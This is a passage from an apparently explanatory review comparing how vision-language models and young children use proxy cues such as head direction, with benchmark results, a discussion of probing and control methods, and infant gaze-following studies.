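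Written descriptions of the videos can reverse the models' default answer of "the same". With these captions, the 12 models still favoured "the same" for number and length. For volume and size, however, they were right on only 1% and 4% of the unchanged quantities but on 80% and 68% of the twins. The researchers suspect that a caption about a continuous change leads models to conclude that the quantity has changed. If the captions mention that the liquid stands lower, the models may be using height as a proxy after all, taking it from the text instead of the video.

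Giving the models more frames did not reliably change their scores, and neither did asking them to describe the events before answering. Asking for the description slightly lowered the scores for number and length.

### Size and the twins

The ConservationBench results do not support the idea that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Accuracy on the twins rose with model size, which explained 24% of the variation, while accuracy on unchanged quantities was almost unrelated to size (2%). Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models may simply be more inclined to answer that something has changed, but that inclination would have lowered their accuracy on unchanged quantities, and accuracy there did not fall.

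The pattern is clearer within a single family of models, where larger versions generally do better. Qwen3-VL got both videos right in 6% of pairs with 2 billion parameters, 7% with 4 billion, 9% with 8 billion and 31% with 32 billion. InternVL3 rose from under 1% with 1 billion parameters to 30% with 38 billion, but the version with 78 billion reached only 15%. Even the best of these models is far below human accuracy.

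### Learning from block towers

Training might replace a model's default answer for a familiar scene with a rule about the objects themselves. One way to check is to train a model on one physical task and test it on another that depends on the same property.

In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on simulated towers and pyramids of blocks. The model had to predict whether a tower would fall, or whether other blocks in a pyramid would fall if a red one were not there. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version was at about chance on both tasks. Afterwards, it reached 61% to 91% accuracy on the kind of structure it had trained on. Training on one kind did not help with the other, but a model trained on both did well on both.

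The task is not easy for people, who judged 63% of the towers and 72% of the pyramids correctly. The trained models could match or beat people on familiar towers, so their weakness was in transferring what they had learned.

Developmental psychologists commonly hold that children learn how objects behave by handling them as well as watching them. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, looked for a similar benefit in VLMs. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two ways. In the interactive version, which used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), the model saw a picture of a tower with one misplaced block, proposed several moves, and received a reward for each based on where the block ended up and whether the tower was stable. In the other version, the model learned from examples of the best move.

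The four tasks were judging whether a tower with a displaced top block is stable, moving that block sideways to the centre, moving a block that lies on the floor sideways to the centre, and moving the floor block both sideways and up onto the tower. The table shows average scores after training on 10,000 pictures. The maximum score is 1 for judging stability and 20 for moving a block.

| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Examples |
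|---|---|---|---|
| judging stability | judging stability | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| top block, sideways | top block, sideways | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| top block, sideways | judging stability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| top block, sideways | floor block, sideways | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| floor block, sideways and up | floor block, sideways | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Both methods produced nearly perfect scores on the trained tasks, but neither transferred reliably to other tasks. Trial and error transferred best from moving the top block to judging stability, where it scored 0.79. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for both methods, but both of its tables give 0.79 for trial and error.) The untrained model was already above chance, so training accounts for only part of that score.

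The failure with the floor block is more surprising, because the rule is the same as for the top block, to move it to the centre, and only the distance is larger. But the score may hide partial success, since the reward drops steeply with distance from the right position. A move in the right direction that stops far short earns about as little as a move in the wrong direction. The 5.4 in the last row is also partly a formatting problem, as the model often gave two numbers when the task asked for one. It scored 12.8 when only valid answers were counted.

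The models may have learned rules about the picture instead of the blocks. The camera never moved and the tower always stood in the middle, so the rule "move the block to the middle of the picture" always worked. Linear probes could predict a tower's stability almost perfectly from the untrained model's activations, but Schulze Buschoff and colleagues point out that a few pixels along the centre line are enough to determine stability. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, models trained to judge stability by trial and error were right 60% of the time and those trained on examples 59%, below the human average and barely better than guessing.

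In one experiment, learning to move the top block did help a model learn to judge stability. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that had already learned to move the block, received up to 100 further training steps on judging stability and learned faster than a model without that earlier training. Part of its lead came from having already learned the answer format, but it stayed ahead after the other model had learned the format too.

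These experiments involve much less interaction than a child has with a pile of blocks. In the main version, the model makes one move and receives a number, but never sees the tower stand or fall. In a version with three pictures, the model saw the results of two earlier moves before making its own. It learned this task well, but what it learned did not transfer even to the version with one picture. The earlier moves were supplied, so the model still never saw the outcome of a move it had chosen. In a closer comparison, the model would build a tower over many steps, see each result, and then judge towers from new angles.

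## What each kind of test can show

Researchers have used eight kinds of test on the cases so far. Each answers a different question and leaves at least one other explanation open.

| Test | Question it answers | Explanation it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | How often is the model right on typical pictures? | It follows a proxy that usually agrees with the answer | GazeFollow |
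| Incongruent items | Is it still right when the proxy points to a wrong answer? | It can read the diagnostic cue but trusts the proxy more | Head and eyes in the photographs by Zhang and colleagues |
| Options that identify errors | Which wrong answer does it prefer? | Different causes lead to the same wrong option | FlipSet |
| Reversed-answer pairs | Does its answer change when the truth does? | It gives a fixed answer, or the altered picture confuses it | Concept hacking |
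| Input removal | How much can it answer without the picture? | It ignores those other clues when it has the picture | ConservationBench with blank frames |
| Linear probe | Can a simple classifier read the information from the activations? | The probe uses a shortcut, or the model never uses the information | Ostriches with three legs |
| Steering | Does changing the activations change the answer? | The answer is too fixed to move, or the change affects something else | CARD |
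| Fine-tuning | Can it learn to answer correctly? | It learns a new shortcut, or a skill it did not have before | GazeLLE, trained on the controlled photographs |

### Equal scores from different rules

Suppose a test has 100 photographs of a man looking at one of three objects, and his head and eyes point to the same object in 70 of them. A model that always follows the head scores 70%. A second model finds the target from the eyes in 55% of the photographs and guesses in the rest. It also scores 70%, which is 55% plus a third of the remaining 45%. On the 30 photographs where the head and eyes disagree, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores 70%.

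A third model can read the eyes in only 40% of the photographs and follows the head in the rest. It scores 100% on the congruent photographs, 40% on the incongruent ones and 82% overall, so it beats the second model despite being worse at reading eyes. Scoring above chance on incongruent photographs doesn't rule out a shortcut, because this model's 40% is above the 33% expected from guessing even though it follows the head most of the time.

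### Scores below chance

A score well below chance is easier to interpret, because guessing would not produce it. The model must systematically prefer wrong answers, and that preference could come from the picture, the question or the options. With 100 questions and three options each, a guesser gets fewer than 24 right only about one time in fifty.

By this standard, GazeLLE's score of 16% on incongruent photographs before fine-tuning is clear evidence of a preference. GPT-5.2's score of 28% is too close to the roughly 30% expected from guessing to be clear evidence, so the evidence for a preference in GPT-5.2 comes from the study's other tests.

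A low score doesn't identify the preference behind it. For example, a model that always answers "the same" scores 0% on the ConservationBench twins without using the video. Answer options that each represent a different mistake can narrow down the cause. In FlipSet, three-quarters of all answers repeated the string as the camera showed it.

A model can also score below chance on pairs of items because it gives nearly every item the same answer. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) asked models whether a caption was sarcastic about an image. Each image came with a sarcastic caption, a mismatched one taken from a similar image, and a literal description. The proxy is the mismatch between caption and image, since sarcastic captions usually conflict with the image too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly for only 13.4% of images, where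 guessing would give 25%. It nearly always answered "no", so it recognised only 13.9% of the sarcastic captions, and its score on pairs could not have been higher than that.

The model's internal preference for "yes" over "no" was higher for a sarcastic caption than for a mismatched one in about 90% of comparisons (an AUROC of 0.90). The model could therefore tell the two kinds of caption apart better than its answers showed, but its threshold for answering "yes" was too high.

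A text classifier that saw only the captions was right 99.6% of the time, probably because the sarcastic captions came from social media and the literal ones from a language model. A model can therefore score well on this test without understanding how the captions relate to the images. LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored 50.6% with the images and 71.6% without them on the same pairs.

### Answering without the picture

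In *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate two ways a model can answer without looking at the diagram. It can use memorised knowledge, such as facts about the diagram's subject, or hints in the wording of the question and its options. They tested 15 open models on 1,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, with four kinds of multiple-choice question: recognising an element, understanding a relation, connecting the diagram to background knowledge, and reasoning about it.

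Removing the diagram would not separate the effect of general knowledge from that of the question's wording, because a model could answer from either. Chi and colleagues therefore used blank images only for the recognition questions, where general knowledge should help least. One of these asks which colour stands for the television channel ITV4 in a graph. They put the effect of wording at about 15%. This is probably the margin above the 25% expected from guessing, which would mean the models averaged about 40% without the diagram, compared with 81% with it.

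To estimate the effect of memorised knowledge, the researchers compared the models' scores on each kind of question with the diagram present. The models averaged 81% on recognition and 86% to 88% on the other three. Recognition should be the easiest, so the researchers attribute the gap of roughly 5 points to memorised knowledge that helps with the other questions.

This second estimate is weaker because the recognition questions may just be harder. When the models received the diagram's content as sentences, recognition scores were still the lowest of the four, by about 2 points on average, so part of the gap seems unrelated to reading diagrams.

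The estimate for wording has limits too. The researchers had discarded diagrams whose recognition question Gemini could answer without the image, so an unscreened benchmark might contain more hints. The diagrams come from Wikipedia, so a model may also remember the ITV4 graph's colours from training, and an answer from memory would be counted as an effect of the wording.

Testing with a blank image also shows only what a model can do without the diagram, and the model may not rely on the same hints when the diagram is there. Changing the colours in the graph while keeping the question and options would test this, because a model that relies on memory or wording would still give the original answer.

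### When the probe takes the shortcut

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut just as a VLM can. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* when they probed the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B for information about diagrams. Each diagram had five coloured shapes (nodes), each labelled with a letter, and arrows between them. One probe was trained to predict the colour of node A from the activations at a single image patch.

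In pilot experiments, such probes reached 100% accuracy on some patches by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, whether or not the patch belonged to node A. This method is always right at node A's position if node A is in the same place in every diagram in a test set, as it was in each of the final test sets.

To solve this problem, the researchers added an equal number of training diagrams with no node A, for which the right answer was "not available". A red patch was then no longer enough reason to answer "red". According to Yoshida and colleagues, this worked. In principle, a probe could still report the local colour whenever it detected node A anywhere in the diagram. Swapping the letters of two nodes while leaving their colours in place would show whether a probe does this.

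The improved probes detected information that the model's answers did not reflect. When asked which way the arrow between nodes A and B pointed, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet linear probes could read the arrow's direction from the model's activations, most clearly at the words in the question that name the two nodes. The model also did poorly (55.9%) when asked whether a path led from A to B through a third node. On this question the probes were only slightly above chance, so the evidence for unused information is much weaker.

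Yoshida and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information the probes detected. They replaced the activations at patches where a probe did well with an average activation, and compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random patches. For the shape of a node, this lowered accuracy by up to 56 points more than the random replacement did, so the model does use those patches. For arrows, the test is inconclusive because accuracy was already too close to chance to fall much. CARD had a similar problem with the lever decision, where the models' answer was too fixed for steering to be informative.

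Fine-tuning only the language model on 4,900 diagrams raised accuracy on arrow direction from 53.9% to 70.8%, while the probe results hardly changed. Since the vision encoder stayed the same, it must already have supplied usable information about the arrows. But the language model may have learned a new way to work out the direction instead of using a signal it already had. The researchers acknowledge that their probes could have missed such a change.

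They also looked for a cause in the training texts of LLaVA-1.5, an older model that performed at chance level when identifying arrow direction. Only 0.03% of the samples in its first training set and 0.10% in its second described which way an arrow points.

### Random-label controls

A probe can also do well by memorising its training examples. If it has to name the grammatical category of each word, for example, it could just learn that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure such memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

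For the control, researchers give each word a random category, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. They then calculate the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, memorisation could explain most of its success. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation if the probe scores only 30% on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective (had a larger gap between the two scores) than more flexible probes with similar accuracy on the real labels, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

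Accuracy on the random-label control depends on the model's activations as well as on memorisation by the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were given activations from a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, which makes the control a poor match for a real language task.

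A bigger problem is that a random-label control can miss shortcut learning, because random labels break the label's link to the proxy as well as to the diagnostic cue. If each diagram had a random label, a probe that relies only on the colour of a patch would do badly on the control, so its selectivity would be high and the shortcut would go unnoticed. Yoshida and colleagues did not use a random-label control, and one would not have replaced the "not available" answer.

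A better control for this purpose keeps the proxy informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one with text-only models. The probes predicted from a model's activations whether it would succeed, but they might have done this just by detecting the activations' position. The researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which kept position exactly as predictive. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

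In the gaze case, the equivalent would be to shuffle the gaze labels among photographs with the same head direction. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use head direction, so if a probe trained on the real labels did better on new photographs, it would have to be using something else, most likely the eyes.

### The objection from naturalness

One objection to incongruent items is that they are unnatural. If people nearly always look where their head points, inferring gaze from head direction may be a sensible strategy, and a test full of exceptions penalises it.

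A calculation with two objects shows how strong this objection is. Suppose the head points to the right object in 95% of everyday pictures, and a model reads the eyes correctly in 90%, with errors that don't depend on the head. When the two cues conflict, the model's reading of the eyes is right in 4.5% of all pictures (0.05 × 0.90) and the head is right in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.10), so the head is right in about two out of three conflicts. With only these two cues, a model does best on everyday pictures by always following the head, although it will then score 0% on incongruent items.

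If the model read the eyes correctly 99% of the time, the eyes would give the correct answer in 84% of the conflicts, and the model should follow them instead. The weight it should give the head therefore depends on how well it can read the eyes.

A test of competence has to separate head direction from eye direction. On congruent pictures, where the two match, using either cue gives the same answer, so no number of such pictures can show which one a model uses.

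This justifies including incongruent items, but the calculation limits what a low score on them can prove. A model that reads the eyes correctly 90% of the time and sensibly follows the head would score the same as one that can't read the eyes at all. To distinguish the two, researchers can tell the model that the head is uninformative, or check whether its answers change at all with the eyes.

In the gaze study, GPT-5.2's answers changed little when the prompt advised it to focus on the eyes or when only the eyes were changed. Its errors are therefore unlikely to come from a deliberate preference for the head. It probably can't read the eyes well enough.

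The objection is stronger when the question is how often a system will fail in use, because each score must then be weighted by how common that kind of item is. GPT-5.2 scored 45% on congruent photographs and 28% on incongruent ones. If 5% of real pictures were incongruent, it would score about 44% overall. Its head bias would lower its score by less than a point, far less than its errors on congruent pictures would. GazeLLE, which scored 63% and 16%, would score about 60%. If 30% of real pictures were incongruent, GazeLLE would drop to 49% and GPT-5.2 to 40%.

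Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth. Zhang and colleagues point out that English has a phrase for the larger conflicts, "sidelong glances", which shows that they happen but not how often.

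## How children learn to read eyes, hands and goals

Children also rely on head direction first. Infants follow an adult's head turn from about 3 months of age, but most children can't say what someone is looking at from the eyes alone until about age 3, according to *The rapid development of explicit gaze judgment ability at 3 years* (Doherty, Anderson and Howieson). Since children eventually learn to use the eyes, their development may suggest what kind of experience a model lacks.

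### Following a head turn

Infants can't answer questions, so researchers watch where infants look. An adult sits opposite the infant, makes eye contact and then turns towards a toy. An infant who looks at the same toy has followed the adult, but may have relied on the direction of the adult's head, the direction of the eyes or just the movement.

Early gaze following is imprecise. Brooks and Meltzoff (2002), in *The Importance of Eyes*, describe experiments with two toys on the same side of the room. Infants turned to the correct side but usually stopped at the first toy they came to, even when the adult was looking at the other one. A VLM that picks the object next to a pointing hand makes a similar mistake.

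Corkum and Moore (1995) tested whether infants aged 6 to 19 months follow the direction of an adult's head or eyes. In some trials the adult moved only the eyes, in others only the head, and in others the head and eyes in opposite directions. The youngest infants who followed reliably were 12 months old, and they followed the head. According to Brooks and Meltzoff, no age group in the study followed the eyes when the head stayed still. By 18 months, however, infants followed the head and eyes together more often than the head alone, so the eyes had some influence.

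Caron, Butler and Brooks (2002) found this influence earlier, using a modified procedure. According to Moll and Tomasello (2004), infants of 14 months, but not 12 months, looked more when the head and eyes turned together than when the head turned but the eyes stayed straight ahead.

### Open and closed eyes

The odd sight of a head turning one way while the eyes go another might confuse infants who would otherwise use the eyes, so Brooks and Meltzoff kept the head turn the same and varied whether the eyes were open. They tested 96 infants aged 12, 14 or 18 months. In each of four trials, an adult turned silently towards one of two identical toys placed far to the left and right. For half of the infants, she closed her eyes before turning. Infants scored +1 for looking first at her toy, −1 for looking first at the other toy and 0 for looking at neither.

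The infants' total scores averaged 1.75 when her eyes were open and 0.46 when they were closed. When her eyes were closed, the infants more often looked at neither toy, and they rarely chose the wrong one in either condition. When her eyes were open, 28 of 48 infants also pointed at the correct toy at least once, compared with 8 of 48 when her eyes were closed.

*The development of gaze following and its relation to language* (Brooks and Meltzoff, 2005) repeated the test with 96 younger infants. At 9 months, 12 of 16 infants looked at the correct toy at least once when the adult's eyes were open, and 10 of 16 did so when the adult's eyes were closed. At 10 months, the average scores were 1.06 with open eyes and 0.06 with closed eyes, and at 11 months they were 0.88 and −0.06. The researchers conclude that infants start to take account of the eyes between 9 and 10 months. The evidence for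 this precise age is modest, because the difference between the age groups did not reach the usual level of significance (p < 0.10).

These experiments show that infants notice whether the eyes are open, but not that they can tell where the eyes point. In the trials with open eyes, the head and eyes always pointed to the same toy, so an infant could succeed by following the head whenever the eyes were open. That rule would fail on the incongruent photographs that Zhang and colleagues used with VLMs.

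Infants also seem to apply the rule to closed eyes before they apply it to other obstacles to seeing. In a second experiment, the adult wore a cloth as either a blindfold or a headband. Infants of 14 and 18 months followed her more when she wore the headband, but 12-month-olds did not make this distinction.

### Infants and apes looking at the ceiling

Tomasello and colleagues (2007), in *Reliance on head versus eyes in the gaze following of great apes*, tested whether great apes and human infants follow a person's head or eyes. An experimenter "looked" at the ceiling with his eyes only, with his head only (eyes closed), with both or with neither. The apes followed mainly the head, although the eyes had some effect. The infants relied almost entirely on the eyes.

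The closed eyes may explain part of the conflict with Corkum and Moore. Brooks and Meltzoff showed that infants follow a head turn less when the eyes are closed, so their weak response to the head alone doesn't prove that they can read eye direction. The condition in which only the eyes moved is better evidence, because the head gave no cue to the direction.

The comparison between species is less secure. Perea-García, Teuben and Caspar (2025), in *Look past the cooperative eye hypothesis*, point out that the study included only 19 apes, which watched a member of another species from behind a barrier, while the infants watched a human with no barrier. They know of no replication. In a later study at the same centre, chimpanzees followed another chimpanzee on video but not a human, and human infants did not follow apes. *Chimpanzees: Joint Visual Attention* found in experiments that chimpanzees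 followed a human's eye movements when the head stayed still. The original study did measure a difference between apes and infants, but this may reflect the apes' unfamiliarity with human eyes as much as any inherited difference in how they follow gaze.

### Saying what someone is looking at

Children who follow an adult's gaze may still be unable to say what the adult is looking at. In *A new look at gaze* (Doherty and Anderson, 1999), 2- to 4-year-olds were shown drawings and had to say what someone was looking at, or which of two people was looking at them. Only 6% of the 2-year-olds and younger 3-year-olds passed both tasks. Over 70% passed a similar task with a pointing hand, so most of them understood this kind of question. Even the younger children did well when the head also pointed towards the target.

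Doherty and colleagues later tested 54 children with drawings, photographs and a live experimenter. In the photographs, a man faced forward and moved only his eyes, by about 25 degrees, to look at one of four objects. To pass, a child had to identify the object correctly in at least three of four trials, which would happen about 5% of the time by guessing. Most 3- and 4-year-olds passed, but only a minority of 2-year-olds did.

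Children might have looked where the eyes pointed and named whatever they saw, without judging the other person's gaze. To test this, the researchers placed the objects either around the child or between the child and the experimenter. When the objects surrounded the child, turning to the target would hide the others from view, which should have made the task easier. But 18 children failed this version and 21 failed the other, a small difference. In another task, the children had to choose which of two people was looking at a ball, which they could not have worked out just by looking at the ball.

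A second study used smaller angles, of 10 and 15 degrees, with 76 children aged 3 to 6 and 15 adults. Performance improved gradually, from chance at 3 years to nearly adult level at 6. A head turn in the same direction as the eyes helped, but 3-year-olds were still at chance when head and eyes turned by only 10 degrees. Similarly, GPT-5.2 followed the head but still missed more than half of the congruent photographs.

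### Why following comes before stating

The tasks differ in the precision they require, which may explain part of the age gap. In Brooks and Meltzoff's experiments, the adult turned her head about 70 degrees to the left or right, so knowing the correct side was enough. Doherty and colleagues used eye movements of 25 degrees or less, without a head turn. But precision is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because most 2-year-olds also failed to identify which of two people was looking at them.

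Doherty and colleagues describe two other explanations. Infants might already understand gaze as adults do, but in a form they can't yet put into words or use in deliberate choices. Alternatively, children might have two systems, an early one that directs their own attention and a later one that judges where someone else is looking. In *The development of mentalistic gaze understanding* (Doherty, 2006), he argues that 18-month-olds represent a spatial link between a viewer and an object, but don't represent seeing as a mental state.

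A later experiment supports the idea of two systems. Doherty reports that preschool children's own attention shifts with the pattern of light and dark in another person's eye, but not with the eye's geometry. When the children judge where the person is looking, they use both about equally. Adults' attention responds to both. The difference between the children's two responses doesn't establish that the later system depends on an understanding of minds, since the responses could use different visual information for other reasons.

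Doherty's finding loosely parallels the finding that some VLMs' activations contain information that their answers don't reflect. The evidence differs, though, because Doherty compared two of children's behaviors, while the VLM studies compared a model's answers with probe results.

### Adults are not free of the proxy

Adults read eyes much better than 3-year-olds, but the head still influences their judgements. Perea-García and colleagues note that many experiments show this influence when the head and eyes point in different directions. Adults also misjudge eye direction itself, and tend to judge a look 10 degrees to the side as 15 degrees (Vida, 2012).

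The rest of the scene can outweigh both cues. If a woman holds a tea bag while looking at a vase near a kettle, the tea bag suggests that she will use the kettle next. For *Influence of Scene Context on Eye Movements During Gaze Perception*, Karmakar, Liu and Eckstein (2026) edited photographs to add such an object to the person's hand without changing the head or eyes. They tested 180 people online and 20 with an eye tracker, using 26 pairs of pictures. Observers tended to correctly choose the object the person was looking at when the hand was unedited, but tended to choose the object related to the held item when one was added.

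GazeLLE made similar errors on GazeFollow, often choosing an object in someone's hands or at the centre of an activity. A preference for the most plausible target therefore doesn't distinguish VLMs from people.

### Hands as an easier guide

Infants can also find out what a parent is attending to from the parent's hands. *Joint Attention without Gaze Following* (Yu and Smith, 2013) tracked the eye movements of one-year-olds and their parents while they played with toys. The infants rarely looked at their parent's face. They looked at the objects in their own or the parent's hands, and since people usually look at what they are handling, infant and parent often ended up looking at the same toy.

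When a parent is holding a toy, the parent's hand is a better proxy for gaze than the head. The hand touches the target, so the infant doesn't have to follow a line from the parent's head across the room to find it. This proxy fails when the parent holds one toy and looks at another.

Boyer, Harding and Bertenthal (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of infants' joint attention*, showed 16 videos of people performing simple actions to 8-month-olds, 12-month-olds and adults. All three groups looked more at hands and objects than at faces. The actors' gaze and actions both influenced where adults and 12-month-olds looked, but this was only partly true of the 8-month-olds.

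Infants also learn early that a reach is directed at an object. In Woodward's 1998 experiments, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either to the same place for the other toy or to a new place for the same toy. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, which suggests that they had remembered the reach by its goal rather than its path. They did not show this preference when a rod replaced the hand.

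Swapping the toys separates two features of reaching that usually go together, as an incongruent item does for gaze. Doherty and colleagues report that when Woodward used a similar design for looking in 2003, 12-month-olds responded to a change in the object an actor looked at, but younger infants did not. Infants therefore seem to connect a hand with its goal several months before they connect a look with its target.

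### A model that learns gaze from hands

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, built a computer model around this order of events. The model learns from unlabeled videos but starts with one built-in preference, for "mover events", in which something moves into contact with a still object and makes it move or change.

The model first learns to recognise hands. When someone picks up a cup, the model detects motion entering the place where the cup stands, then motion leaving it, and then a change in how the place looks. A hand probably caused the change. The model collects images of whatever caused the change in each of these "mover events" and learns from them what hands look like. In comparisons by Ullman and colleagues, it learned to recognise hands better from mover events than from other cues, such as motion in general.

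The model then uses the same events to learn about gaze. It assumes that a person who touches an object is usually looking at it. If f is the position of the face in the picture and c is the point of contact, the direction to learn is

d = (c − f) / |c − f|

The model stores the appearance of the face together with the direction d. When it is later given a face without a hand movement, it estimates where the person is looking from the directions stored with similar faces.

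Suppose a father reaches for a cup on his left. His hand is easier to interpret than his gaze, so the model uses the hand's contact with the cup to label the image of his face "looking left" without being given his gaze direction. After many such events, the model can estimate his gaze when his hands are still.

The point of contact has an advantage over the head as a source of labels, because it doesn't depend on where the head faces. If the father glances at the cup without turning his head, the point of contact still gives roughly the right direction. But the model can learn from this difference only if its record of the face includes enough detail of the eyes. If the record contains mainly the outline and angle of the head, the model will learn to follow the head. The networks studied by Hermann and colleagues had the same problem. Even with good labels, they relied too much on the cue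 that was easiest to extract.

The model shows that a machine can learn something about gaze from mover events, but it does not show that infants learn this way. Its labels assume that people look at what they touch, so they are wrong when people look elsewhere.

Head cameras worn by children let researchers train models on what a child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of one child's video and the accompanying speech. The network learned to match many words with the objects they name, but a model could pass this test of naming without using anyone's gaze. To test whether the trained model uses gaze, researchers would have to show it the same head with the eyes in different positions.

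### Inborn understanding or learning

Researchers disagree about how much of this ability is innate. On nativist accounts, infants are born sensitive to eyes or to other people's wish to communicate. On learning-based accounts, infants discover that looking where an adult looks tends to reveal something interesting, which they can do without first understanding attention or intention.

Newborns detect an object faster if a face on the screen has just looked towards it, which is evidence for the nativist side. But Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, note that this happens only when the newborns can see the eyes move, so they may be responding to motion.

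Researchers have a similar dispute about the role of eye contact in gaze following. In *Gaze following in human infants depends on communicative signals* (Senju and Csibra, 2008), 6-month-olds followed an adult's gaze after signals such as eye contact, but not after another event that caught their attention. *Is ostension any more than attention?* replicated the effect of eye contact but found that infants also followed the adult's gaze after the adult shivered, a non-communicative action. A larger study, cited by Silverstein and colleagues, found that infants followed gaze without any preceding cue. Eye contact may help mainly because it gets the infant to pay attention.

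Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) report that Corkum and Moore had partial success in training infants of 8 to 9 months to follow gaze when the infants had not done so on their own. This shows that infants can learn some of the behaviour through reward, but not that they normally learn it that way.

Nagai and colleagues similarly trained a robot to follow a person's gaze. The person held up an object and looked at it, and the robot used a neural network to turn its head based on its camera image of the person's face. If the turn brought the object to the middle of the robot's view, the network stayed the same. Otherwise, small random changes to the network made the wrong turn less likely. The robot learned to follow gaze left and right before up and down, because faces looking sideways differed more from one another than faces looking up or down.

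Silverstein and colleagues tested whether infants learn in the same order. They showed infants a photograph of a face surrounded by four copies of an object, and changed only the eyes in the photograph. Of the time they spent looking at the objects, the 40 infants aged 12 months spent 34% on the correct one when the eyes pointed left or right, and 18% when the eyes pointed up or down. With four objects, chance is 25%. (The paper gives 50%, but its statistics fit 25%.) The 18-month-olds also followed only horizontal gaze, and the 6-month-olds followed neither horizontal nor vertical gaze.

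A simpler explanation for these averages is that infants ignore the eyes and spend two-thirds of the time on the left and right objects. Each of these would then get about 33% of the time, and the upper and lower objects about 17% each, which is almost exactly the pattern at 12 months. The control trials don't rule this out, because they showed only one object and gave infants no choice. Comparing the time spent on the left object when the eyes point left with the time when they point right would show whether infants follow the eyes.

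If the infants did follow only horizontal gaze, that would also be hard to reconcile with the finding that other infants followed a live experimenter's eyes to the ceiling. The experimenter moved his eyes, while Silverstein and colleagues used still pictures, so the lack of movement could be one reason for the difference.

Silverstein and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for simple learning can't rule out a richer understanding. An infant who learns from rewards may also understand that people see things. Such evidence only shows that following gaze doesn't require that understanding.

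### What could move a child past the head

Children can usually find what someone is looking at by following the direction of the head, so they need a reason to use a less obvious cue, such as the eyes. One possible reason is feedback from whether they find the right object. For example, a child who follows the direction of a parent's head to a cup, then sees the parent smiling at a key, has evidence that the head was misleading.

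This evidence can come only from looks in which the head and eyes point in different directions. In an invented example, a child follows 50 looks a day and the two differ in 5% of them, which gives two or three informative cases a day, or about 900 a year. If the child doesn't notice the eyes in most of these cases, progress will be slow.

Doherty and colleagues report that when an adult looked behind a solid screen, many 18-month-olds tried to look around it, while 14-month-olds rarely did. The older infants had apparently learned to expect an object where an adult was looking, even if they couldn't see it yet. The experiment doesn't show that they learned this by finding objects where adults looked.

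A partner's responsiveness also matters, although the evidence is more about whom infants follow than which cue they use. Johnson and colleagues found that 12-month-olds followed the turns of a furry toy animal even when it had no face, as long as it had previously reacted to what they did. In *Automated Gaze-Contingent Objects Elicit Orientation Following in 8-months-old Infants*, Deligianni, Senju and colleagues (2011) found that infants followed the turn of an object with no human features only if it had responded to their gaze. So responsiveness can make infants follow a turn, but they can't learn to read eyes from an object without a face.

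Meltzoff and Brooks (2007) suggest that infants learn about other people's closed eyes from closing their own, since they stop seeing each time. This would explain why infants respond to closed eyes at a younger age than they respond to blindfolds, which they rarely wear. In their 2008 training experiment, 12-month-olds who had tried an opaque blindfold became less likely to follow a blindfolded adult's head turn. This is the most direct evidence in this section that a child's own experience changes how the child uses a cue, although it concerns whether a person can see, not where the eyes point.

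Movement may also help. In *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* (Rubio-Fernandez, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), eight people who had gained sight after treatment for congenital cataracts saw still pictures of a man looking at an object, then videos in which he turned towards it, then still pictures again. They did better with the videos and the last pictures than with the first pictures. The improvement on still pictures suggests that seeing a head turn can help people interpret a head that isn't moving, though practice could account for some of the improvement.

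### Rows of coins and other viewpoints

Children also begin with coarse cues when they judge quantities and viewpoints. In Piaget's test of number conservation, a child agrees that two rows have the same number of counters, and then the experimenter spreads out one row. Children under about 6 or 7 often say the longer row now has more.

Later researchers questioned whether these children really lacked the concept. In *Conservation accidents*, McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974) had a "naughty" teddy bear, rather than the experimenter, disturb the row, and many more children said the number was unchanged. When an adult deliberately changes something and repeats the question, a child may think the answer should change too.

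But the teddy bear could also distract children so much that they miss what it does to the counters and answer "the same" correctly by luck. Moore and Frye (1986) tested this by having the teddy add or remove a counter, and children often failed to notice. The twin videos in ConservationBench are a similar control, because always answering "the same" fails there too.

The age at which children can take another viewpoint depends on what the task asks. In Piaget's three-mountain task, young children often pick the picture that shows their own view rather than the view from another side. In a later, simpler task by Martin Hughes, most children between 3½ and 5 could hide a doll where toy policemen could not see it. Hughes's task only requires knowing what each policeman can see (Level 1), while Piaget's requires knowing how the scene looks from another side (Level 2).

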